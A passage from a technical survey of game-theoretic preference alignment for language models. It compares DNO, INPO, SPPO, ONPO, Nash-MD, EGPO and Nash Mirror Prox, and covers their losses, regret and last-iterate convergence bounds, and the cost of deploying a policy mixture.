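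DNO in this form needs exact win rates against the current policy, which nobody has. Rosset and colleagues therefore run a different algorithm in their experiments, and it is close to iterated DPO. Its loss on each chosen pair is

−log σ( κ [u(y_w) − u(y_l)] ),

with a coefficient κ in place of 1/η. This is DPO with the previous round's policy as the reference policy. It is also the DNO loss with z set to 1, as if the winner's advantage were beyond doubt.

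Setting z to 1 is a poor approximation unless the scale changes. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 1. Even a response that beats everything, paired with one that loses to everything, would get a target weight of only σ(1), about 0.73. In the first step of the three-response game, the win rates of A and B differ by 0.167, which gives a weight of 0.54, barely above 0.5.

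Rescaling raises the ceiling on the target weight. Multiplying both the difference in win rates and the factor 1/η by a constant c leaves the exact solution unchanged, because both sides of the relation scale by the same factor, but the target weight becomes σ(c · difference), which can approach 1. With c = 10, the weight for A against B rises from 0.54 to 0.84. Rosset and colleagues note that a large c worsens the guarantee for a given amount of data, so they keep c moderate by training only on pairs whose win rates differ by a large margin. A difference of 0.5 reaches a weight of 0.95 with c = 6, while a difference of 0.1 needs c = 30.

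Each round of the practical version has four stages:

1. The current policy produces five responses to each prompt, and the training set adds a sixth from GPT-4-Turbo, which acts as a teacher.
2. GPT-4-Turbo also acts as the judge. It reads the six responses side by side and rates each on a six-point scale for qualities such as correctness, expert knowledge and concision. A simple filter marks highly repetitive responses as losers.
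3. Only a response rated 5 or 6 can be a winner. Its partner must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner came from the policy in training, because the teacher's responses seldom score below 5 and a wider margin would rarely let the policy beat them.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with the DPO loss for at most one pass, together with a declining share of pairs from earlier rounds, at most 30% from the round before and 15% from the one before that. The older pairs are there to stop it from relapsing into earlier mistakes.

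The rating stage loses some of the generality that motivates the game. Six ratings put the responses to a prompt in one order, with ties, so they cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Rosset and colleagues call the judge a best-effort general preference model because it sees all the candidates together. A rating can therefore depend on the other candidates, but the training pairs for one prompt can never contradict each other.

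Zhang and colleagues describe practical DNO as an online version of DPO, and Wu and colleagues call it essentially the same as iterative DPO. Rosset and colleagues say the resemblance is deliberate, and conclude from it that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the equilibrium of any preference function.

In an idealised case, practical DNO stays at an equilibrium of the original game if that equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Suppose that pairs are drawn independently from the current policy, with no filtering and no teacher, and that the DPO loss reaches its minimum in every round. The loss then fits Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons among the policy's own responses. As Halpern and colleagues explain for reward models, those scores rank responses by their average win rate in the data. At such an equilibrium, every response has an average win rate of one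 half, so the fitted scores are equal and the policy doesn't change. Online DPO lacks this property because it always measures changes from the original reference policy, while practical DNO measures them from the latest policy. But staying at an equilibrium is much weaker than reaching one, and filtering for large margins or adding a teacher's responses can change where the policy settles.

### The losses side by side

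In the table, u(y) is again log[π(y)/π_t(y)], and the entries for sampling and for the oracle follow the published procedures.

| Method | What is sampled | What the oracle supplies | What the loss fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Nothing new; the dataset holds pairs from a fixed policy μ | One winner per pair | Winner–loser log-ratio relative to π_ref, to 1/(2β) |
| Online IPO | Two responses from the current policy | A preference probability from a trained pairwise model | The same log-ratio, to 1/(2β), averaged over both possible labels |
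| IPO-MD | Two responses from a token-by-token mixture of current and reference policies | A preference probability from a trained pairwise model | As in online IPO |
| INPO | In the proof, independent pairs from π_t; in the experiments, the best and worst of eight | One winner per comparison | h_t(π; y_w, y_l), to η/2 |
| SPPO | Five responses from π_t, of which two enter training | Preference probabilities for all pairs among the five | u(y) for each response, to η(P̂ − 1/2) |
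| DNO, in theory | Pairs from any two policies | Exact win rates against π_t | σ([u(y) − u(y′)]/η), to σ(difference in win rates) |
| DNO, in practice | Five responses from π_t and one from GPT-4-Turbo | A rating for each response | σ(κ[u(y_w) − u(y_l)]), to 1, on large-margin pairs |

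## Why plain self-play guarantees only the average policy

Each loss in the previous section approximates one mirror descent step. Even if every step were exact, with unlimited comparisons and a policy able to represent any distribution, repeating the step in the original game would not be guaranteed to bring the policy to equilibrium. The average of the policies across the steps gets close to an equilibrium, but the last policy can be far from one.

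### From low regret to a small duality gap

*Regret* measures how much better a player could have done, in hindsight, by using one fixed policy throughout. In self-play the opponent at round t is the current policy π_t, and a policy wins half the time against itself. The regret after T rounds is therefore

R_T = max over π of Σ_t [P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2].

A *no-regret* algorithm is one for which R_T / T goes to zero as T grows, whatever opponents it meets.

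Let π̄ be the uniform mixture of π_1 to π_T, which picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. The win rate of any policy against π̄ is the average of its win rates against π_1 to π_T, so the best opponent of π̄ wins 1/2 + R_T/T of the time. In a symmetric game the duality gap is twice the best opponent's excess over one half, which gives

duality gap of π̄ = 2R_T / T.

Swamy and colleagues state this as a general reduction. When any no-regret algorithm plays against itself, the gap of its average policy shrinks as fast as the algorithm's regret per round.

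For the mirror descent step with β = 0, a bound on the regret takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over the responses of any fixed policy π gives

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π ‖ π_t) − η P(π ≻ π_t) + log Z_t,

where Z_t is the normalising constant, the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from π_t. Those win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Summing over the rounds cancels all the KL terms except the first and the last, and the last cannot be negative. What remains is

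η Σ_t [P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_1) + Tη²/8.

Let D be the largest possible value of KL(π ‖ π_1). Choosing η = √(8D/T) makes the regret at most √(DT/2) and the duality gap of the mixture at most √(2D/T). In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove a looser bound with the same rate, 4√(D/T).

The other methods have matching results. For INPO, Zhang and colleagues bound the mixture's duality gap in the regularised game by a constant times max(Bβ, 1) · √(D/T), where B limits how far the log-probability of any response, under any policy the algorithm can reach, may differ from its value under the reference policy. The KL penalties turn the equality above into an inequality, because a mixture's divergence from the reference policy is at most the average divergence of its components.

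*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) reports that SPPO guarantees a gap of about 1/√T for the average policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) groups DNO with SPPO as methods that converge only on average. Both methods target the same exact step, so the regret argument applies to both.

Swamy and colleagues extend the result to sequences of H actions, each chosen from a set of size |A|. With payoffs rescaled to between −1 and 1, their average policy is within 8H√(log|A| / T) of equilibrium. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the average policy approaches equilibrium faster, at a rate of about 1/T.

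All these bounds are weak for the number of rounds that developers run, which is three in INPO's experiments. In the three-response game, D is log 3, or about 1.10, and bringing √(2D/T) down to 0.1 takes 220 rounds. For a language model, D is minus the log-probability of its least likely response. Many texts of a few hundred tokens have a starting probability of e^(−200) or less, so D is at least 200 and the same target takes at least 40,000 rounds.

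### How the final policy drifts away

The equation for KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) also describes the individual policies. Set π to π*, an equilibrium of the original game, and suppose that π* has *full support*, meaning that it gives every response some probability. No response wins more than half the time against π*, and weighted by π* their win rates average exactly one half, so each must equal one half. It follows that π* wins exactly half the time against every policy, and the equation becomes

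KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) + (log Z_t − η/2).

The term in brackets is never negative, because log Z_t is always at least η/2. If π_t has full support, the term is zero only when all responses have the same win rate against π_t, and then π_t is already an equilibrium. Whenever the term is positive, the step moves the policy further from π*. A smaller step size slows this drift but cannot reverse it.

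In the three-response game with η = 1, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy rises from 0.143 at the uniform start to about 0.146 after one step. Close to the equilibrium, the policy spirals slowly outward, and the divergence nearly doubles with each loop of about 59 rounds.

With η = 10 the cycle is visible within a few rounds:

| Policy | Shares of A, B, C | KL from equilibrium | Best opponent | Duality gap |
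|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.14 | A, wins 60% | 0.20 |
| Round 3 | 0.77, 0.01, 0.22 | 0.65 | C, wins 57% | 0.15 |
| Round 5 | 0.33, 0.00, 0.67 | 0.87 | C, wins 53% | 0.07 |
| Round 9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.06 | B, wins 69% | 0.39 |
| Round 13 | 0.02, 0.94, 0.04 | 2.02 | A, wins 87% | 0.74 |
| Mixture of rounds 1 to 13 | 0.23, 0.20, 0.57 | 0.02 | A, wins 52% | 0.05 |

The policy moves towards A, then towards C, which beats A, then towards B, which beats C. By round 15 it answers A 98% of the time. Each of the thirteen policies has a larger duality gap than their mixture. The divergence rises steadily, but the gap does not. The gap is small at round 5, but B, which beats C, has almost vanished by then, so the policy keeps moving towards C.

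A real language model's equilibrium policy gives gibberish almost no probability, so it won't have full support in any useful sense. Against a policy that still gives losing responses, π* can win more than half the time. The excess over one half, multiplied by η, then lowers the KL divergence, while the bracketed term still raises it. So self-play can make steady progress while there are plainly bad responses to remove, and start circling once the remaining responses are good ones that beat one another. This may be why a few rounds of training help even without a guarantee for the final policy.

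The final policy does converge if, as He et al. assume, one response does at least Δ better than every alternative against every possible opponent response. Each exact step then multiplies that response's odds against any alternative by at least e^(ηΔ), so the policy converges to it exponentially fast. But the assumption rules out cycles among the best responses, and a well-fitted reward model would rank the same response first.

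Swamy and colleagues observed the circling when they trained a simulated four-legged robot, MuJoCo's Ant, on an artificial preference over where it ended up. Each position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre were preferred. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads the robot's end points evenly over all the slices. During training, the robot kept sweeping out full circles and matched the equilibrium only on average over time.

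Wang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck and one round of betting. They plot the current policy's duality gap and report that standard deep reinforcement learning methods converge poorly by this measure, even in such a small game. Neither experiment involves a language model, so neither shows how large the effect is in preference training.

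### Optimistic updates

The current policy cycles because each update is based on win rates that are already out of date. *Optimistic* mirror descent updates the policy using a prediction of the next win rates. Zhang and colleagues use it in Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO) for the original game, which has no KL penalty in the payoff.

ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy π′_t alongside the one it plays. To get π_t, it takes a step from π′_t using the previous round's win rates as a forecast. After observing the real win rates against π_t, it goes back to π′_t and takes the step again with those, which gives π′_{t+1}. Combining the two steps gives

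π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})] ).

The update counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones, so the policy responds to how the win rates are changing as well as their current values. ONPO fits both policies on the same set of comparisons, using INPO's pairwise label loss. It needs no extra labels, but it trains two models per round.

Optimism improves the average policy's convergence rate from 1/√T to 1/T, so making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many. The proof bounds the regret by how much the win rates change between rounds, minus a term that grows with how much the policy moves. In self-play the win rates change only because the policy moves, so the second term cancels the first.

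The version of the ONPO paper published at NeurIPS in 2025 also includes a guarantee for the final policy. If the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8, KL(π* ‖ π_t) shrinks at least as fast as C^(−t), up to a constant factor, for some C greater than 1. The 1/T bound doesn't require a unique equilibrium, but it covers only the mixture. Zhou, Fazel and Du listed ONPO without a final-policy guarantee in a comparison table in March 2025, but they may have been describing the preprint from the month before.

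This convergence is called linear, but it can be slow because C depends on the game and can be very close to 1. In the three-response game with η = 1/8, a linear approximation around the equilibrium shows the KL divergence halving only about every 3,900 rounds. The theorem also assumes exact updates, but a network trained on a finite set of comparisons makes only approximate ones.

Momentum also extrapolates, but it does not have this effect. The accelerated method of He and colleagues trains a policy π̂_{t+1} and then multiplies it by (π̂_{t+1} / π̂_t)^α before the next round. When one response is uniformly best, this multiplies the exponent in the final policy's convergence rate by 1/(1 − α). In the cyclic three-response game, however, momentum makes the policy spiral outwards about two and a half times as fast, by the same linear approximation with η = 1 and α = 0.3, the value they use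 in their main experiments. Their experiments use the DPO loss, not SPPO's, so they do not test the result for general preferences.

### What it costs to deploy the mixture

Since the guarantee covers the mixture, a developer could deploy the mixture. To sample from it, a server picks one checkpoint at random for each prompt and generates the whole response with it, which takes no more computation than running a single model. Wang and colleagues object that deploying the mixture means maintaining several models for joint inference, which requires prohibitive amounts of storage and computation, but they overstate the computation. The server would need to run every checkpoint only if it averaged their next-token probabilities, which produces a different distribution that the guarantee doesn't cover. Averaging the checkpoints' weights doesn't give the mixture either.

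Storage grows with the number of rounds. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so three checkpoints take about 48 gigabytes, which is manageable, but hundreds would be a burden. Developers can reduce this by training small adapters, sets of extra weights that are often less than 1% of the model's size, on top of one shared base model. Zhang and colleagues note in the ONPO paper that practical runs have so few rounds, typically three, that the uniform mixture could be deployed directly.

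A less obvious drawback is the quality of the early policies. In the theorems for INPO and ONPO, the mixture starts with π_1, which in practice is the supervised fine-tuned model. With T = 3, a third of all answers would come from a model with no preference training. INPO's theorem also leaves out π_4, the policy the third round produces. The developer would also have to test each checkpoint for safety, since users would receive answers from all of them.

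In practice, developers deploy a single late checkpoint. INPO and ONPO both output the last policy. Swamy and colleagues return the mixture in the theoretical version of their algorithm, but in the practical version they return the checkpoint that does best on validation data. The guarantee for the average policy does not cover the last policy or the best validation checkpoint. Validation can detect a checkpoint that has become worse overall, but testing against a fixed opponent selects the checkpoint that best exploits that opponent, which may not be the hardest to beat. INPO has a separate theorem for its last policy, but the theorem depends on the KL penalty in the regularised game.

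### Computing the equilibrium at inference time

Averaging takes almost no computation if the game is small enough to solve separately for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) does this without changing the language model's weights. Its *Best-of-Nash* method samples N responses from a base policy and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It then solves a linear program for the equilibrium over those N responses and samples its answer from that equilibrium.

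The other method, *Nash Mirror Descent*, replaces the linear program with optimistic self-play on the same table of comparisons and returns the average policy. A policy here is a list of N probabilities, one per response, so a running average is easy to keep. Self-play is also faster than the linear program when N is large. With both methods, the number of comparisons grows with the square of N, so 64 responses to one prompt require 2,016 comparisons.

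The guarantees depend on the preference model's error ε and the coverage C_uni. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, on pairs from the base policy. The coverage is one divided by the base policy's probability for its rarest response. If N is at least 4 log(2/ε) · C_uni, the duality gap in the true game is at most 3ε · C_uni for Best-of-Nash and 5ε · C_uni for Nash Mirror Descent. For example, with three equally likely responses and ε = 0.02, the Best-of-Nash bound is 0.18 and requires N to be at least 56 samples.

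For free-form text, C_uni is so large that neither bound is useful for a real model. A sharper analysis could not remove the dependence on C_uni in general, because Hosseini and colleagues construct cases in which every algorithm has a gap of at least ε · C_uni / (2√2). When a scalar reward exists, the best achievable error grows only with the square root of the coverage of a single target policy.

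The experiments use 100 prompts from each of three datasets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, and N = 64. A language-model judge compares each answer with a reference answer in both orders, and a draw counts as half a win. On the TL;DR summarisation data, the win rate rises from 62.9% for the base model to 73.5% with Best-of-Nash and 73.1% with Nash Mirror Descent. Both methods roughly match a version of the same model fine-tuned with DPO on this dataset. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of general requests, the win rate rises from 44.1% to 68.8% with Best-of-Nash and 67.8% with Nash Mirror Descent. On the instruction-following dataset UltraFeedback, it rises from 23.9% to 48.8% with Best-of-Nash and 46.7% with Nash Mirror Descent.

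These are win rates against fixed reference answers, so they measure whether selection improves the responses, not how close the result is to an equilibrium. Both methods also depend on what the base policy can produce. If it almost never generates a good answer to a prompt, reweighting its samples cannot produce one. Hosseini and colleagues accept that fine-tuning is still necessary in that case.

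## Final-policy guarantees for the regularised game

Plain self-play drifts away from equilibrium because nothing in the original game pulls the policy back. In the regularised game, the KL penalty draws the policy towards the reference policy at each mirror descent step, which allows several methods to guarantee that the last policy converges, as well as the average.

In this section, π* is the equilibrium of the regularised game. The guarantees bound KL(π* ‖ π_T), which is zero when the last policy, π_T, is the equilibrium. Training usually starts at the reference policy, π_ref. Since π* scores at least one half against π_ref in the regularised game, β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is at most P(π* ≻ π_ref) − 1/2, which is at most 1/2. The starting divergence is therefore at most 1/(2β), or 5 when β = 0.1, and a bound on the final divergence above that gives no information. A divergence of 0.01 is small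 because, by Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' win rates against any opponent then differ by at most about 7 percentage points.

### How the penalty turns cycling into contraction

In logarithms, the mirror descent step is

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + c,

where c is the same for every response. The equilibrium equation expresses log π_ref(y) as log π*(y) − P(y ≻ π*)/β plus a constant. Substituting this gives

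log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π*(y) + η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π*)] + c′.

Without the term in brackets, each round would move the log-probabilities a fraction ηβ of the way to those of π*. This term causes the circling, and it appears because the oracle compares responses with those of the current policy rather than the equilibrium policy.

Now suppose that the step could use win rates against the next policy, π_{t+1}, instead of π_t. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, call this the implicit update. Average both sides of the equation over responses from π_{t+1}, and subtract the average over responses from π*. The bracket then contributes η times

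P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_{t+1}) − P(π_{t+1} ≻ π*) − P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) + P(π* ≻ π*) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0.

The remaining terms are all KL divergences:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) − (1 − ηβ) KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − ηβ KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π*).

The last two terms can only reduce the divergence from equilibrium, so each round multiplies it by at most 1 − ηβ, even if the preferences contain cycles. With ηβ = 1, the policy reaches the equilibrium in one step. But the implicit update can't be run, because it depends on the next policy, which is what it is meant to compute. The methods below differ mainly in which policy they substitute for the next one.

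The ordinary step uses the current policy, so the win rates no longer cancel completely. The remainder is at most η times the change in the policy between rounds, which is itself roughly proportional to η, so the error is of order η². In the three-response game with η = 1 and β = 0.1, the contraction easily outweighs this error. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium, the divergence falls by about 18% per round. With β = 0, the policy would spiral outwards.

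### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues replace the opponent with π_t^mix, the geometric mixture that IPO-MD borrowed, here with weight ηβ on the reference policy and 1 − ηβ on the current one. Each round of Nash-MD computes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^mix(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^mix)).

The ordinary step starts from the same mixture, so the two methods differ only in the opponent. The policy plays against a slightly more conservative version of itself, and the developer doesn't need to store any earlier checkpoints. Munos and colleagues prove that

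KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

With a fixed step size, this bound never falls below 2η/β, where the contraction and the error balance. Smaller steps lower the floor but slow the contraction. The solution is to start with large steps and shrink them. With η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), the contraction factor is t/(t + 2), and multiplying the inequality by (t + 1)(t + 2) gives

(t + 1)(t + 2) KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ t(t + 1) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 8/β².

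Each round adds at most 8/β² to the total, so after T rounds the total grows in proportion to T. Dividing by the weight T(T + 1) leaves

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

For β = 0.1, the bound stays above 5, the largest possible starting divergence, for about the first 160 rounds. It falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds.

The error floor comes from the algorithm itself, not just the proof. With a fixed step size, Nash-MD settles on the best reply to its mixture, as IPO-MD does, and this generally differs from π*. Shrinking the steps removes the error because the mixture then approaches the current policy. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) observed the floor in simulated games with exact updates. Nash-MD converged quickly at first, then levelled off at a larger duality gap than the best methods.

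Nash-MD's bound does not depend on how rare any response is. Munos and colleagues contrast it with MTPO, a method by Shani and colleagues for multi-turn conversations. MTPO uses the ordinary step and also has a guarantee for its last policy, but its speed depends on the inverse of the reference policy's smallest positive response probability, and this inverse is very large for long texts.

### INPO's theorem for the last policy

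INPO, whose loss on winner–loser pairs implements the ordinary step, also has a theorem for its last policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 8C²η².

Here C is the larger of 1 and Bβ, where B is the limit on log-probabilities from INPO's theorem for the average policy. A fixed step size gives a floor of 8C²η/β. The same shrinking steps as in Nash-MD give

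KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C² / (β²(T + 1)).

Zhou and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues assume the limit B without verifying it, which they say is not straightforward to do. The limit can be verified briefly, however, for exact steps that start at the reference policy. Let the spread s_t be the difference between the largest and smallest values of log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)] over all responses. Each step multiplies the spread by 1 − ηβ and adds at most η, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. The spread starts at zero, so it never exceeds 1/β. The limit therefore holds with B = 1/β, which makes C equal to 1. The objection still applies to a trained network, whose steps are only approximate.

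Even with C = 1, the bound is far too weak for the runs developers carry out. At β = 0.1 it is 800 for π_3 and 640 for π_4, the policy INPO outputs after three rounds, but the divergence could not have exceeded 5 to begin with. The bound would take about 640 rounds to become informative.

The published experiments are even further from the range where the theorem is useful. They fix η = 200 and ηβ = 1/3, so β = 1/600. The starting divergence is then at most 300, but the bound never falls below 960,000. Support for INPO's results after three rounds therefore has to come from measurements.

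Unlike Nash-MD, the ordinary step has π* as its exact resting point, so its floor comes from the proof. The policy can converge all the way to π* with a fixed step size if the steps are small enough. To see why, return to the two negative KL terms in the equation for the implicit update. The ordinary step also produces them. Pinsker's inequality shows that they outweigh the leftover error whenever

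η ≤ 4β / (1 + 4β²).

The divergence then falls to at most 1 − ηβ times its previous value in every round. For β = 0.1, the largest allowed step is about 0.38, and with that step the divergence halves at least once every 18 rounds. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves a related last-policy guarantee for mirror descent, provided the step size suits the particular preferences.

This condition may be stricter than a given game requires. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, the linear approximation predicts convergence near the equilibrium for any η below about 8.6. The greedy best reply cycles because it corresponds to η = 10, which is above this limit. At β = 1/600, the limit in the same game falls to about 0.29, while INPO's experiments used η = 200. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, but it also weakens the pull towards the reference that would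 stop the policy from cycling.

### EGPO: a trial step before the real one

Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) approximates the implicit update by estimating the next policy. The predictive update of Cen and colleagues maintains two policies, which Zhou and colleagues reduce to one by using the symmetry of the preference game.

Give each response its own parameter θ(y), with π(y) ∝ exp(θ(y)). EGPO first takes an ordinary step to a trial policy:

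θ_{t+1/2}(y) = (1 − ηβ) θ_t(y) + ηβ θ_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t).

It then measures win rates against the trial policy, returns to the starting point, and takes the real step:

θ_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) θ_t(y) + ηβ θ_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}).

The trial policy is much closer to the next policy than the current policy is. The remaining error is small enough that the negative KL terms offset it, even with fairly large steps. The proof therefore has no η² term, and the step size does not need to shrink.

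With exact win rates and η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π* ‖ π_0).

The convergence is linear, as in ONPO's guarantee for the final policy. For three responses and β = 0.1, the largest allowed step size is 1/7.1, at which the bound halves about every 49 steps. For a million responses and the same β, it halves about every 14 million steps.

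EGPO measures win rates twice per round. Cen and colleagues also analyse an optimistic method that measures them only once, reusing the win rates from the previous trial step much as ONPO does in the original game. Their theorem for this method holds only for step sizes about half as large, so the two methods need similar numbers of measurements.

The trial step helps most when β is small. In the three-response game with η = 1 and β = 0.01, the linear approximation gives a halving time of about 80 rounds for the ordinary step and 22 for EGPO. At β = 0.1 the times are 3.6 and 3.1 rounds, so the ordinary step needs fewer measurements in total, because EGPO takes an extra one each round. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, EGPO's advantage was also greatest at β = 0.01, the smallest value they tried, and plain mirror descent performed about as well at larger values.

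**Noisy win rates.** Zhou and colleagues also cover the case in which each win rate contains a random error that averages to zero and is independent across responses. This adds

4σ² log(3|Y|) / β

to the bound on the expected KL divergence, where σ² measures the size of the errors. The policy still approaches the equilibrium at the same rate, but the guarantee stops at this level. Estimating each response's win rate from m independent comparisons gives σ² = 1/(4m). In the three-response game with β = 0.1, the added term is about 22/m, so bringing it down to 0.01 takes some 2,200 comparisons per response for every measurement. With a million responses, the figure rises to about 15,000 comparisons for each one.

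**Single gradient steps.** In practice, a developer minimises INPO's loss only approximately in each round, and the resulting error can build up. Zhou and colleagues avoid this inner problem by making each EGPO update a single gradient step on a version of the online IPO loss:

( log[π(y)/π(y′)] − log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] − [I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″)] / β )².

The responses y and y′ come from the uniform distribution over all responses, and y″ comes from the opponent. I(y, y″) is 1 if the oracle prefers y to y″ and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore compares y and y′ each with y″, but never with each other.

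With one parameter per response, the expected gradient for θ(y) is, up to a constant shared by all responses,

(4/|Y|) · [θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − P(y ≻ opponent)/β].

A gradient step with learning rate ηβ|Y|/4 reproduces the update exactly. The opponent is π_t in the trial step and π_{t+1/2} in the real step, but both gradient steps start from θ_t. Zhou and colleagues show that mirror descent and Nash-MD have similar single-step implementations. In their simulations, the older policy-gradient version of Nash-MD converged only when β was large.

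### Nash Mirror Prox and the number of responses

The dependence on |Y| in EGPO's theorem comes from one loose inequality. This dependence leads to the halving time of 14 million steps and would make the theorem useless for language, where the number of possible responses is far greater than a million. The proof requires a limit on how much a change in policy can alter win rates. Zhou and colleagues use the largest row sum of the table of preference probabilities, which can be as large as |Y|, but the largest single entry, which is at most 1, is enough. With that substitution, their argument for the KL bound works for η up to 1/(β + 3), and at β = 0.1 the bound halves about every 21 steps for any number of responses. The theorem of Cen and colleagues already used the largest entry.

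Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, prove a guarantee with no dependence on |Y|. They define their method, Nash Mirror Prox, by two optimisation problems. The trial policy maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (β/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_t),

and the next policy maximises the same expression with π_{t+1/2} as the opponent in the first term. The parameter λ controls how far each step may go. Solving these problems gives exactly the two EGPO updates, with ηβ = λ/(1 + λ). For exact steps, then, Nash Mirror Prox and EGPO are the same algorithm, and the difference lies in the step size that each theorem permits.

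If β is at most 1/2, Tiapkin and colleagues allow λ up to 2β, which corresponds to η = 2/(1 + 2β). At β = 0.1 that is a step of about 1.67, compared with 0.14 in EGPO's theorem for three responses and 0.0000005 for a million. Starting from the reference policy, the result is

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 + 2β)^(−T) / (2β).

The bound halves about every four rounds at β = 0.1. A companion result shows that the log-probability of every response converges linearly, up to a shared constant, so the guarantee also covers rare responses.

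The table compares the theorems at β = 0.1, with exact updates and a starting divergence of 5, the largest possible. The second row applies the condition η ≤ 4β/(1 + 4β²) to the ordinary step.

| Method | Opponent in the real step | Win-rate measurements per round | Bound on KL(π* ‖ π_T) | Rounds until the bound reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's theorem, shrinking steps | Current policy | 1 | 32/(β²(T + 1)) | 320,000 |
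| Ordinary step, small fixed η | Current policy | 1 | (1 − ηβ)^T / (2β) | 159 |
| Nash-MD, shrinking steps | Mixture with the reference | 1 | 8/(β²(T + 1)) | 80,000 |
| EGPO's theorem, a million responses | Trial policy | 2 | (1 − ηβ)^T / (2β) | 124 million |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Trial policy | 2 | (1 + 2β)^(−T) / (2β) | 35 |

The first two rows describe the same update, and so do the last two. Much of the apparent difference between methods therefore comes from the analysis and the choice of step size. The trial step still has a theoretical advantage when β is small, because the ordinary step's guaranteed contraction per round is then about 4β², compared with 2β for Nash Mirror Prox. At β = 0.01, these are 0.04% and 2%.

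Tiapkin and colleagues measure convergence by the number of preference queries. In an exact update, each query supplies the win rate of every possible response against the current opponent, not the result of a single comparison. Thirty-five rounds require 70 such queries.

Tiapkin and colleagues also analyse inexact steps, where the log-probability of each response in every trial and real step is within δ of its correct value, up to a shared constant. After about (1 + β)/(2β) · log(1/δ) rounds, the final trial policy scores at most 4√δ/β below one half against its best opponent in the regularised game. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 at β = 0.1 requires a δ of about 0.0000016 for every response. Their analysis of policy gradients requires a batch size of order 1/δ², which for this δ is about 400 billion before constants. They stress that a nearly minimal training loss may not be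 enough, since the loss can be low while the probabilities of rare responses are badly wrong.

### What the proofs assume

All of these theorems assume a tabular policy, with a separate parameter for each response. A gradient step can change one response's score without affecting another's, apart from the shared normalisation. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts and responses, so training on one pair changes the probabilities of many responses that nobody compared. EGPO's single gradient step exactly matches the mirror descent update only for a tabular policy. With a network, EGPO still avoids an inner optimisation loop, but the contraction proof no longer applies. Zhou and colleagues leave the extension to networks for future work.

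Apart from the inexact version above, the theorems for Nash-MD, INPO and Nash Mirror Prox also assume exact steps, which require exact win rates. EGPO's theorem allows noisy win rates only if the errors average to zero. Labels from people chosen at random from a population meet that condition for that population's preferences. Labels from a learned preference model or a language-model judge with a consistent bias towards long answers do not, and collecting more of them will not remove the bias.

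A biased oracle defines a different game with a different equilibrium. If the oracle's win rates are off by at most ε for every response, comparing the two equilibrium equations shows that the equilibria differ by at most ε/(2β) in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of responses. A smaller penalty β therefore leaves the equilibrium more exposed to the oracle's errors. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.1 at β = 0.1, but at β = 1/600 it is 6, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1.

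Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, study a broader class of games in which players can give extra weight to bad outcomes; the regularised game is the special case without that weighting. They prove linear convergence for exact extragradient steps, but noisy and biased steps converge only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Smaller steps do not remove the error caused by bias.

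EGPO's noise term covers errors in the win rates but not the error from training on a small sample of pairs. A sampled gradient step changes only the responses in its batch, and the learning rate contains a factor of |Y| to compensate. The resulting errors are large and not independent across responses, so the theorem does not cover them.

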